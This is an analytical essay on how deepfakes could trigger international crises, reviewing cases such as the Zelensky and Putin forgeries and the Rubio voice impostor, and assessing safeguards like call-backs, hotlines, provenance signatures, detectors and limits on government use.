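A fake video of a coup could be more dangerous in another country. Two days before the French video appeared, soldiers in Benin announced on state television that they had overthrown the president. The coup attempt was real, and Nigeria sent fighter jets to help defeat it at the request of Benin's government. A foreign government that believed a similar but fake announcement might have to decide quickly whether to intervene, and if the president's phones were down, the president could not tell it that there had been no coup.

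In March 2022, a deepfake video showed Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky saying that he had resigned and fled Kyiv, and hackers put the same message on the news ticker of the television channel Ukraine 24. According to DFRLab's *AI tools usage for disinformation in the war in Ukraine* (2024), the video was so poor that even pro-Kremlin Telegram channels began calling it fake, though they also boasted that it had made some Ukrainian troops surrender. Zelensky's immediate denial and the video's visible flaws kept it from deceiving many people.

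In June 2023, hackers broadcast a fake address by Vladimir Putin on radio and television stations in Russian regions near Ukraine. The fake Putin said that Ukrainian troops had invaded, declared martial law in three border regions and announced a general mobilisation. The Kremlin said the same day that the address was fake, and no military unit is known to have acted on it.

During four days of fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, a deepfake showed a Pakistani army spokesman admitting the loss of two aircraft, and some Indian news outlets reported it as real. Baig, a researcher in Islamabad, wrote that other false claims, about destroyed Pakistani cities and captured soldiers, were quickly exposed. Both countries were already using force, and no strike is known to have resulted from a fake.

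In February 2026, US strikes hit a school in Minab, Iran, and killed about 170 people, according to Iranian authorities. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) recounts that Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small graves, and that some opposition accounts abroad called it AI-generated before investigators confirmed it was real. The Cipher Brief's *When Deepfakes Become Doctrine* reports another case, in which a bogus research institute ran a meaningless forensic test to discredit a New York Times photograph, and its false conclusion drew over 600,000 views.

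*Russia, 2026.* Some Russian units have used AI to add flag-waving soldiers to real footage of Ukrainian villages they had not captured. In December the Russian command had removed a regiment commander for presenting such videos as proof of advances, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian regiment commander reportedly fired for using AI to fake battlefield gains* (2026). The report is unconfirmed, and it is unclear how long his superiors believed him or who exposed the videos.

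### Staff, time, evidence and motive

Ordinary checks can stop a forgery, as the sceptics say, but only if people use them. In 2008 Zardari's staff dropped a sound procedure in the kind of crisis it was designed for. Russia's AI videos show a different weakness, which is that the officers who report to headquarters have a reason to lie. In October 2026 field commanders prematurely told Putin that they had taken the town of Dobropillia, and the Russian Defence Ministry circulated a fake video of a soldier waving a flag there. According to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian military generates AI deepfakes to claim territorial gains in Ukraine* (2026), a source told the Financial Times that headquarters plans new operations from false reports like these. It is not known whether a video helped to convince Putin.

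A fast correction helped only when the people receiving it wanted the truth. Qatar issued a denial after 45 minutes, but it changed nothing. Mukherjee's denial helped to calm Pakistan within a day. That was soon enough to prevent a war, but Pakistan had already put armed jets in the air. None of these cases tests Dumbacher's main fear, because none involved a leader with half an hour to decide on a nuclear launch.

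Several forgeries came with a second source that seemed to confirm them. In Ukraine, the video and the television ticker carried the same false message. The Russian flag videos are subtler because many use real footage of the village in question. Checking the location of such a video would only seem to confirm it, so the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine* (2026) recommended examining the soldiers and flags instead. Rice's 2008 call to Mukherjee was a better test because it went to the supposed speaker and did not rely on anything the hoaxer had supplied.

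A forgery can also be useful to leaders who know it is false, as Qatar's case suggests. Sometimes outsiders cannot tell whether a leader knows. On 4 July 2026, according to a Putin aide, Putin stressed to Trump in a call that Russia had captured the Ukrainian town of Kostyantynivka. On 3 and 4 July, Russian sources posted at least four videos of soldiers there that were probably or possibly altered with AI, and the institute judged the claims of Russian advances greatly exaggerated. Putin may have been misleading Trump, or his own commanders may have misled him.

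These cases cannot show how often forgeries cause crises. There are only a handful, and they are known because someone leaked, boasted or investigated. Pranksters publish their successes, but an intelligence service that fooled a foreign leader would keep quiet, and so might a government that caught a fake just in time. The 2008 alert became widely known only because unnamed officials talked to a newspaper. The accusation against the UAE also comes from unnamed officials, and Macron is the source for the story of the African president's message.

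## Verification, hotlines and limits on government use

In 2008, Zardari's aides ignored his office's sound rule for handling strange phone calls. Many of the safeguards that analysts propose against deepfakes could fail in the same way, because they rely on frightened people to follow a slow procedure. Each safeguard also blocks only some of the routes from a fake to escalation. For example, a rule that stops a forged phone call would not keep a forged video from enraging a crowd.

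### Checking the caller

The simplest safeguard is to hang up and call back on a number the foreign ministry already holds, or to ask the embassy. Zardari's aides skipped this step. A forger can copy a minister's voice and fake the caller ID, but can't easily answer the minister's own telephone. The check therefore works equally well however convincing the deepfake is, and it stops the forgery before a leader believes it.

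In mid-June 2025 an impostor used an AI-generated voice to pose as the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, and contacted three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress on Signal, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Rubio impersonator used AI in calls to foreign ministers* (2025). Two of the five received voicemails, and a third received a text inviting them to talk on Signal. On 3 July the State Department warned every US embassy and consulate. One official said the hoaxes had failed and were "not very sophisticated", according to Lee's *State Department warns diplomats of AI impostor posing as Marco Rubio* (2025).

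Neither news report explains how anyone spotted the impostor, so the impostor's failure can't be credited to a call-back rule. The State Department thought the impostor probably wanted information or access to accounts. This was a mild test, because an odd invitation to chat is easier to ignore than a threat of war from a foreign minister.

Checking a message is harder when officials are used to doing business informally. Senior US officials had discussed air strikes on Yemen over Signal that March, so a message from Rubio on the app was not obviously suspicious. In another case that spring, someone posing as Susie Wiles, Donald Trump's chief of staff, seemed to have obtained the contacts from her personal phone, although the calls came from a different number. Calling Wiles's real number would have exposed the impostor. But if a forger takes over an account, a reply on the same app goes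 to the forger, so the check has to use a different channel.

Call-backs also fail if nobody can reach the real official, or if an honest colleague confirms something false, as an Indian diplomat did in December 2008. Soldiers need a faster method. Byman and colleagues suggested confirming orders with verification codes from a separate source. An artillery captain could check a video of his commander against a code he already carries. But a captain who loses his codes might refuse a genuine order to cease fire.

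### Hotlines

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, US officials needed about 12 hours to receive, decode, translate and interpret one 3,000-word message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, according to Crypto Museum's *Washington-Moscow Hotline*. The two governments opened a direct teleprinter link the following summer.

The link's security depended on paper tapes of random characters. FAS's *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) made each government responsible for preparing the tapes for its own messages, and couriers took them to its embassy in the other capital for delivery. The sender's machine combined each character of a message with the next one on the tape, writing 1 where their digits differed and 0 where they matched. For example, a message character of 10100 and a tape character of 01101 gave 11001. The receiving machine used a copy of the tape to reverse the step and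 recover 10100. Operators never used the same stretch of tape twice.

A forger without the tape could send only gibberish. But a saboteur who controlled the cable and guessed a message's exact wording could have altered chosen letters, because the method hid messages better than it protected them from changes. The modern link uses secure email, and Pentagon staff test it daily.

The hotline carried written messages and was never a red telephone. According to the Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements*, its designers feared that leaders on a call would depend too much on rapid translation, while text gave them time to read carefully before replying. Each side wrote in its own language. Crypto Museum adds that reliable voice encryption was difficult in the 1960s, and sharing it might have revealed secret technology. A written channel also leaves no voice to clone, though this was not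 a concern in 1963.

A hotline can stop a government from believing a forged message or misreading real events. If a deepfake shows a general saying that a NATO exercise is cover for an attack, Washington can tell Moscow where the bombers are going and when they will return. But the link could fail in all but the most limited nuclear exchange, according to a 1983 warning from a Harvard group cited in *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020). Even in peacetime, a Finnish farmer once cut the original cable with a bulldozer.

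India and Pakistan have a telephone line between the officers who direct their military operations. In 2004 they agreed to add one between senior foreign ministry officials, but Miller says others have called it moribund. As of 2020 they had no direct line between their nuclear commands. The military line did not prevent four days of fighting in May 2025, but on 10 May Pakistan's director of military operations used it to call his Indian counterpart, and they agreed to stop firing that afternoon.

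#### Washington and Beijing

On paper, Washington has hotlines to Beijing, although Dumbacher writes that it has one only to Moscow. The US and Chinese governments announced a secure telephone link between their presidents in April 1998 (Freeman and McFarland, *Seatbelts for Speeders*, 2026). The Pentagon announced a link between the defence ministries on 29 February 2008 (Patterson, *Hotline to Link U.S.-Chinese Militaries*). That April the US defence secretary, Robert Gates, made the first call and congratulated his counterpart on a promotion (DVIDS, *Gates Tests Phone Connection with China*, 2008).

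To use the defence link between Washington and Beijing, one side has to request a call, and the other has 48 hours or more to respond, although they may talk immediately if they wish. An Associated Press report published by Fortune, *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023), describes two occasions when China did not take a US call. In March 2009, Chinese vessels surrounded a US surveillance ship. "No one answered. It just rang," a Pentagon adviser recalled. The two militaries spoke about 24 hours later. In February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call after a US fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. David Sedney, who negotiated the link for the Pentagon, said Chinese staff answered test calls and holiday greetings but put off anything sensitive.

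Freeman and McFarland argue that Beijing believes hotlines would encourage the United States to take more risks near China. Chinese officials also avoid speaking until their top leaders have agreed on a position, which can take days and would give a forger more time to act.

One encouraging exception came in autumn 2020, when Beijing feared that Trump might start a military crisis before the election and General Mark Milley used the defence link to reassure his Chinese counterpart. Freeman and McFarland suggest that China welcomed the call because it thought US action might be imminent. A convincing deepfake of an American attack order could produce the same fear, so Beijing might answer when a call matters most, though one successful call is weak evidence for this.

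Freeman and McFarland also discuss a proposal for a text hotline that would let a junior officer acknowledge a message without replying to it. The sender would at least know it had arrived.

In September 2026 the Chinese and US militaries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, according to *Chinese, US Military to Sign Memorandum on Strengthening Contacts in Crisis* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian state outlet relaying Chinese state television. At talks in Washington on 2 and 3 November, they discussed additional channels, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). Disagreements within the US administration were slowing the memorandum in mid-November, according to Церковный's *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов* (2026), a Russian summary of South China Morning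 Post reporting.

#### True sender, false message

A hotline shows who sent a message but not whether it is true. UPI (1979) reported that President Jimmy Carter used the Moscow link on 28 December 1979 to demand that Soviet troops leave Afghanistan. Leonid Brezhnev replied in a letter that the Afghan government had asked for the troops, most recently on 26 December (Wilson Center Digital Archive, *Excerpt from the Minutes of the CC CPSU Politburo Meeting*, 1979). Afghan leaders had made such requests, but Brezhnev did not mention that Soviet commandos had killed the country's leader, Hafizullah Amin, on 27 December.

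An honest message can also make a crisis worse. During the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, used the hotline to threaten military action unless the fighting stopped within hours. President Lyndon Johnson responded by ordering the US Sixth Fleet closer to Syria. Miller concludes that the hotline intensified the crisis at that point.

### Checking the file

Provenance credentials apply the idea of a trusted sender to photographs and videos. The best-known standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded in 2021. The signing and checking work roughly as follows:

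1. The camera's software computes a hash of the picture, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters even one pixel.
2. It puts the hash in a record with details such as the time and the device, and signs the record with a secret key.
3. The viewer's software checks the signature with a matching public key. A certificate from an organisation it trusts shows whose key it is.
4. The software computes the hash again. If the two hashes match, nobody has altered the picture since the camera signed it.

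An editing program that supports the standard can add its own signed record of each change.

A missing signature doesn't prove that a picture or video is fake. Many cameras don't sign their files, many websites remove the credentials from uploaded pictures, and screenshots don't preserve them. Someone filming a massacre may also delete them for safety. If officials treated every unsigned video as fake, they would reject much of the real evidence from a war and give liars an easy excuse to deny it.

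A valid signature can show that a particular camera recorded a scene, but actors may have staged the scene. The signing system can also fail. In September 2025 Nikon suspended its credential service and revoked its certificates after a photographer found a way to make one of its cameras sign a picture it had not taken.

Credentials are most useful when a government signs all its own statements and everyone knows it does, because an unsigned video of the president would then deserve suspicion. They help less with a shaky clip of an explosion on a border, which is more likely to start a rumour.

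#### Spotting fakes by eye or machine

People are poor at judging unsigned files by eye. A 2024 review by Alexander Diel and colleagues pooled 56 papers and found that people correctly told deepfakes from real material about 55 per cent of the time, little better than chance.

Software does better, though not as well as older tests suggested. In March 2025 Nuria Chandra and colleagues published Deepfake-Eval-2024, a benchmark of material that circulated online in 2024. It contained 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, in 52 languages. On video, the main accuracy score of open-source detectors was about half what it had been on older benchmarks, and the drop was nearly as large for audio and images. The best commercial video detector was right about 78 per cent of the time, while the researchers estimated that trained forensic analysts were right about 90 per cent of the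 time. Generators and some detectors have improved since then.

Even a good detector raises many false alarms when most of the material is real. Suppose analysts receive 1,000 clips in a crisis, of which 50 are fake, and their detector correctly classifies 90 per cent of the fakes and 90 per cent of the real clips. It will catch 45 fakes and miss five. It will also flag 95 real clips, so about two-thirds of its warnings will be wrong. Analysts could use the detector to choose what to examine first, but a commander who ignored every flagged clip would lose a lot of genuine evidence.

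The NATO experiment of late 2025 tested how planning officers respond to a deepfake, which matters more than whether they can spot one. NATO's Allied Command Transformation and its communications agency ran the wider exercise, and Reality Defender made the deepfakes and published the results. The officers had trustworthy analytical tools and detailed situation reports, but also hostile AI tools and a fake news video. They repeatedly trusted the video over accurate reports and ordered military action in a fictional region called Valkenvania, according to Biometric Update's *With NATO experiment, Reality Defender exposes military's deepfake weakness*.

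That account relays the company's version. It omits how many planners took part and how many the video fooled, and it mentions no comparison group that worked without the fake. Some planners might have ordered the attack anyway. Reality Defender, which sells automated detection, concluded that militaries urgently need it. The same result would also support a rule, free to adopt, against ordering an attack on the strength of one video.

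### Slowing the decision

If a fake gets past these checks, rules on the use of force may still prevent a military response. Dumbacher proposes giving intelligence staff a set period to validate the information behind a nuclear decision, and requiring presidents to consult congressional leaders before a first strike. She puts accuracy before speed because the United States could still retaliate after an attack.

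The main objection is that delay may weaken deterrence. If an enemy knew that the president had to wait an hour, it might try to destroy America's land-based missiles, or kill the president, within that hour. Submarines at sea would probably survive and could strike back, which makes such an attack unattractive.

The objection is weaker against a delay before a first strike, because no enemy missiles are on their way. Consulting Congress would not affect retaliation, but it could worry allies such as South Korea, which rely partly on the American threat to use nuclear weapons first if they face defeat. Congressional leaders might also believe the same fake as the president, although each extra person consulted is another who might ask where it came from. A stricter bill, which would require Congress to declare war before a nuclear first strike, has been introduced several times since 2016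 but has never passed.

Dumbacher also wants to keep AI out of early warning and nuclear command. People, not AI tools, would report incoming missiles, and the comparison of satellite and radar data would remain only partly automated. That would reduce the risk of an AI-generated false alarm. It would not stop a deepfake from reaching a president's phone, and it would not have caught the false report about the Chinese ship in 2026, which came from ordinary intelligence work.

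She also proposes that intelligence agencies track where AI-derived information came from and tell policymakers when data is synthetic, which fits that case better. The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency already labels machine-generated content in its reports. With such a label, the commanders preparing to board the ship would have known that a chatbot had helped produce the claim about its cargo.

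### Exposing a fake in advance

A government that learns of a planned forgery can describe it publicly before it appears. On 3 February 2022, US officials said Russia was preparing a graphic video of a staged Ukrainian attack, with corpses, actors playing mourners and military equipment made to look Ukrainian. When a reporter pressed the State Department's spokesman for evidence, he offered little beyond the fact that the government had declassified the claim. The video is not known to have appeared. Russia may have dropped it because of the warning, or may never have meant to use it. Russia invaded three weeks later, but the warning may have made its justifications less believable abroad.

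On 2 March, the Ukrainian government's Centre for Strategic Communications warned that Russia might release a deepfake of Zelensky surrendering, and two weeks later one appeared. Many viewers already expected it. But the video was crude and Zelensky quickly denied it, so nobody can say how much the warning helped.

Exposing a fake before it appears may reveal an intelligence source, and it only works if someone guesses roughly what the fake will show. A government that often predicts fakes that never appear will lose credibility. A government could also abuse the method by announcing that its enemies are about to fake a massacre and then committing a real one.

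### Restraint by governments

Governments could also agree not to make the most dangerous fakes. Byman and colleagues proposed an international code of conduct in their Brookings brief, perhaps under the United Nations. They acknowledged that states already using deepfakes might be unenthusiastic, but thought that even they might accept limits on fakes that disrupt industry or health care. For the United States they proposed a "Deepfakes Equities Process", in which the affected agencies would weigh the benefits of a planned deepfake against its harms. They modeled it on the procedure US officials use to decide whether to exploit a newly discovered software flaw or report it to the software's maker to fix.

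Byman (2024), in *Government Use Of Deepfakes*, a CSIS paper with Daniel Linna and V. S. Subrahmanian, set out how such a process might work. The authors discussed five invented scenarios with six experts, including retired generals and a former White House lawyer. They recommended starting from a presumption against any deepfake. Officials would then ask seven questions:

- Would it work, and is there an honest alternative?
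- Who would see it?
- Could it harm civilians?
- Is it legal?
- Whom does it portray?
- What is its goal?
- Could anyone trace it back?

One retired US general said that a deepfake of a national leader should need the president's approval.

One of the paper's examples shows why the second question is difficult. An intelligence agency might fake a treasonous conversation between Russia's foreign intelligence chief and its top general, then leak it to Vladimir Putin alone. Hardly anyone would see it, but Byman and his co-authors recognised that Putin's response could affect millions of people. It is dangerous to convince a president with nuclear weapons that his top general is plotting against him.

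The laws of war forbid perfidy, such as luring soldiers into an ambush with a fake invitation from the Red Cross, but allow ruses. The Tallinn Manual 2.0, an expert guide to international law in cyberspace, lists bogus orders that seem to come from the enemy as a lawful ruse. A code that banned fake orders would therefore go further than current law.

The obvious objection to a code between governments is that rivals need not follow it. Inspectors cannot count deepfakes as they count missiles, and investigators still disagree about who hacked Qatar's news agency in 2017. The code would not bind private individuals, such as a teenager in Burkina Faso, and a state that wanted a pretext for war would probably ignore it.

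However, a government that avoids deepfakes protects its own credibility even if its rivals use them. If the United States faked a video and the story leaked, foreign governments would have more reason to doubt its real evidence in the next crisis.

Two of the experts interviewed for the CSIS paper supported answering deepfakes with deepfakes, and one favoured flooding the internet with deepfakes. The paper noted that, by that reasoning, Ukraine could have answered the deepfake of Zelensky with many of Putin. That might have deterred another Russian deepfake, but it would also have given Russian soldiers more reason to doubt a real order from Putin to stop fighting.
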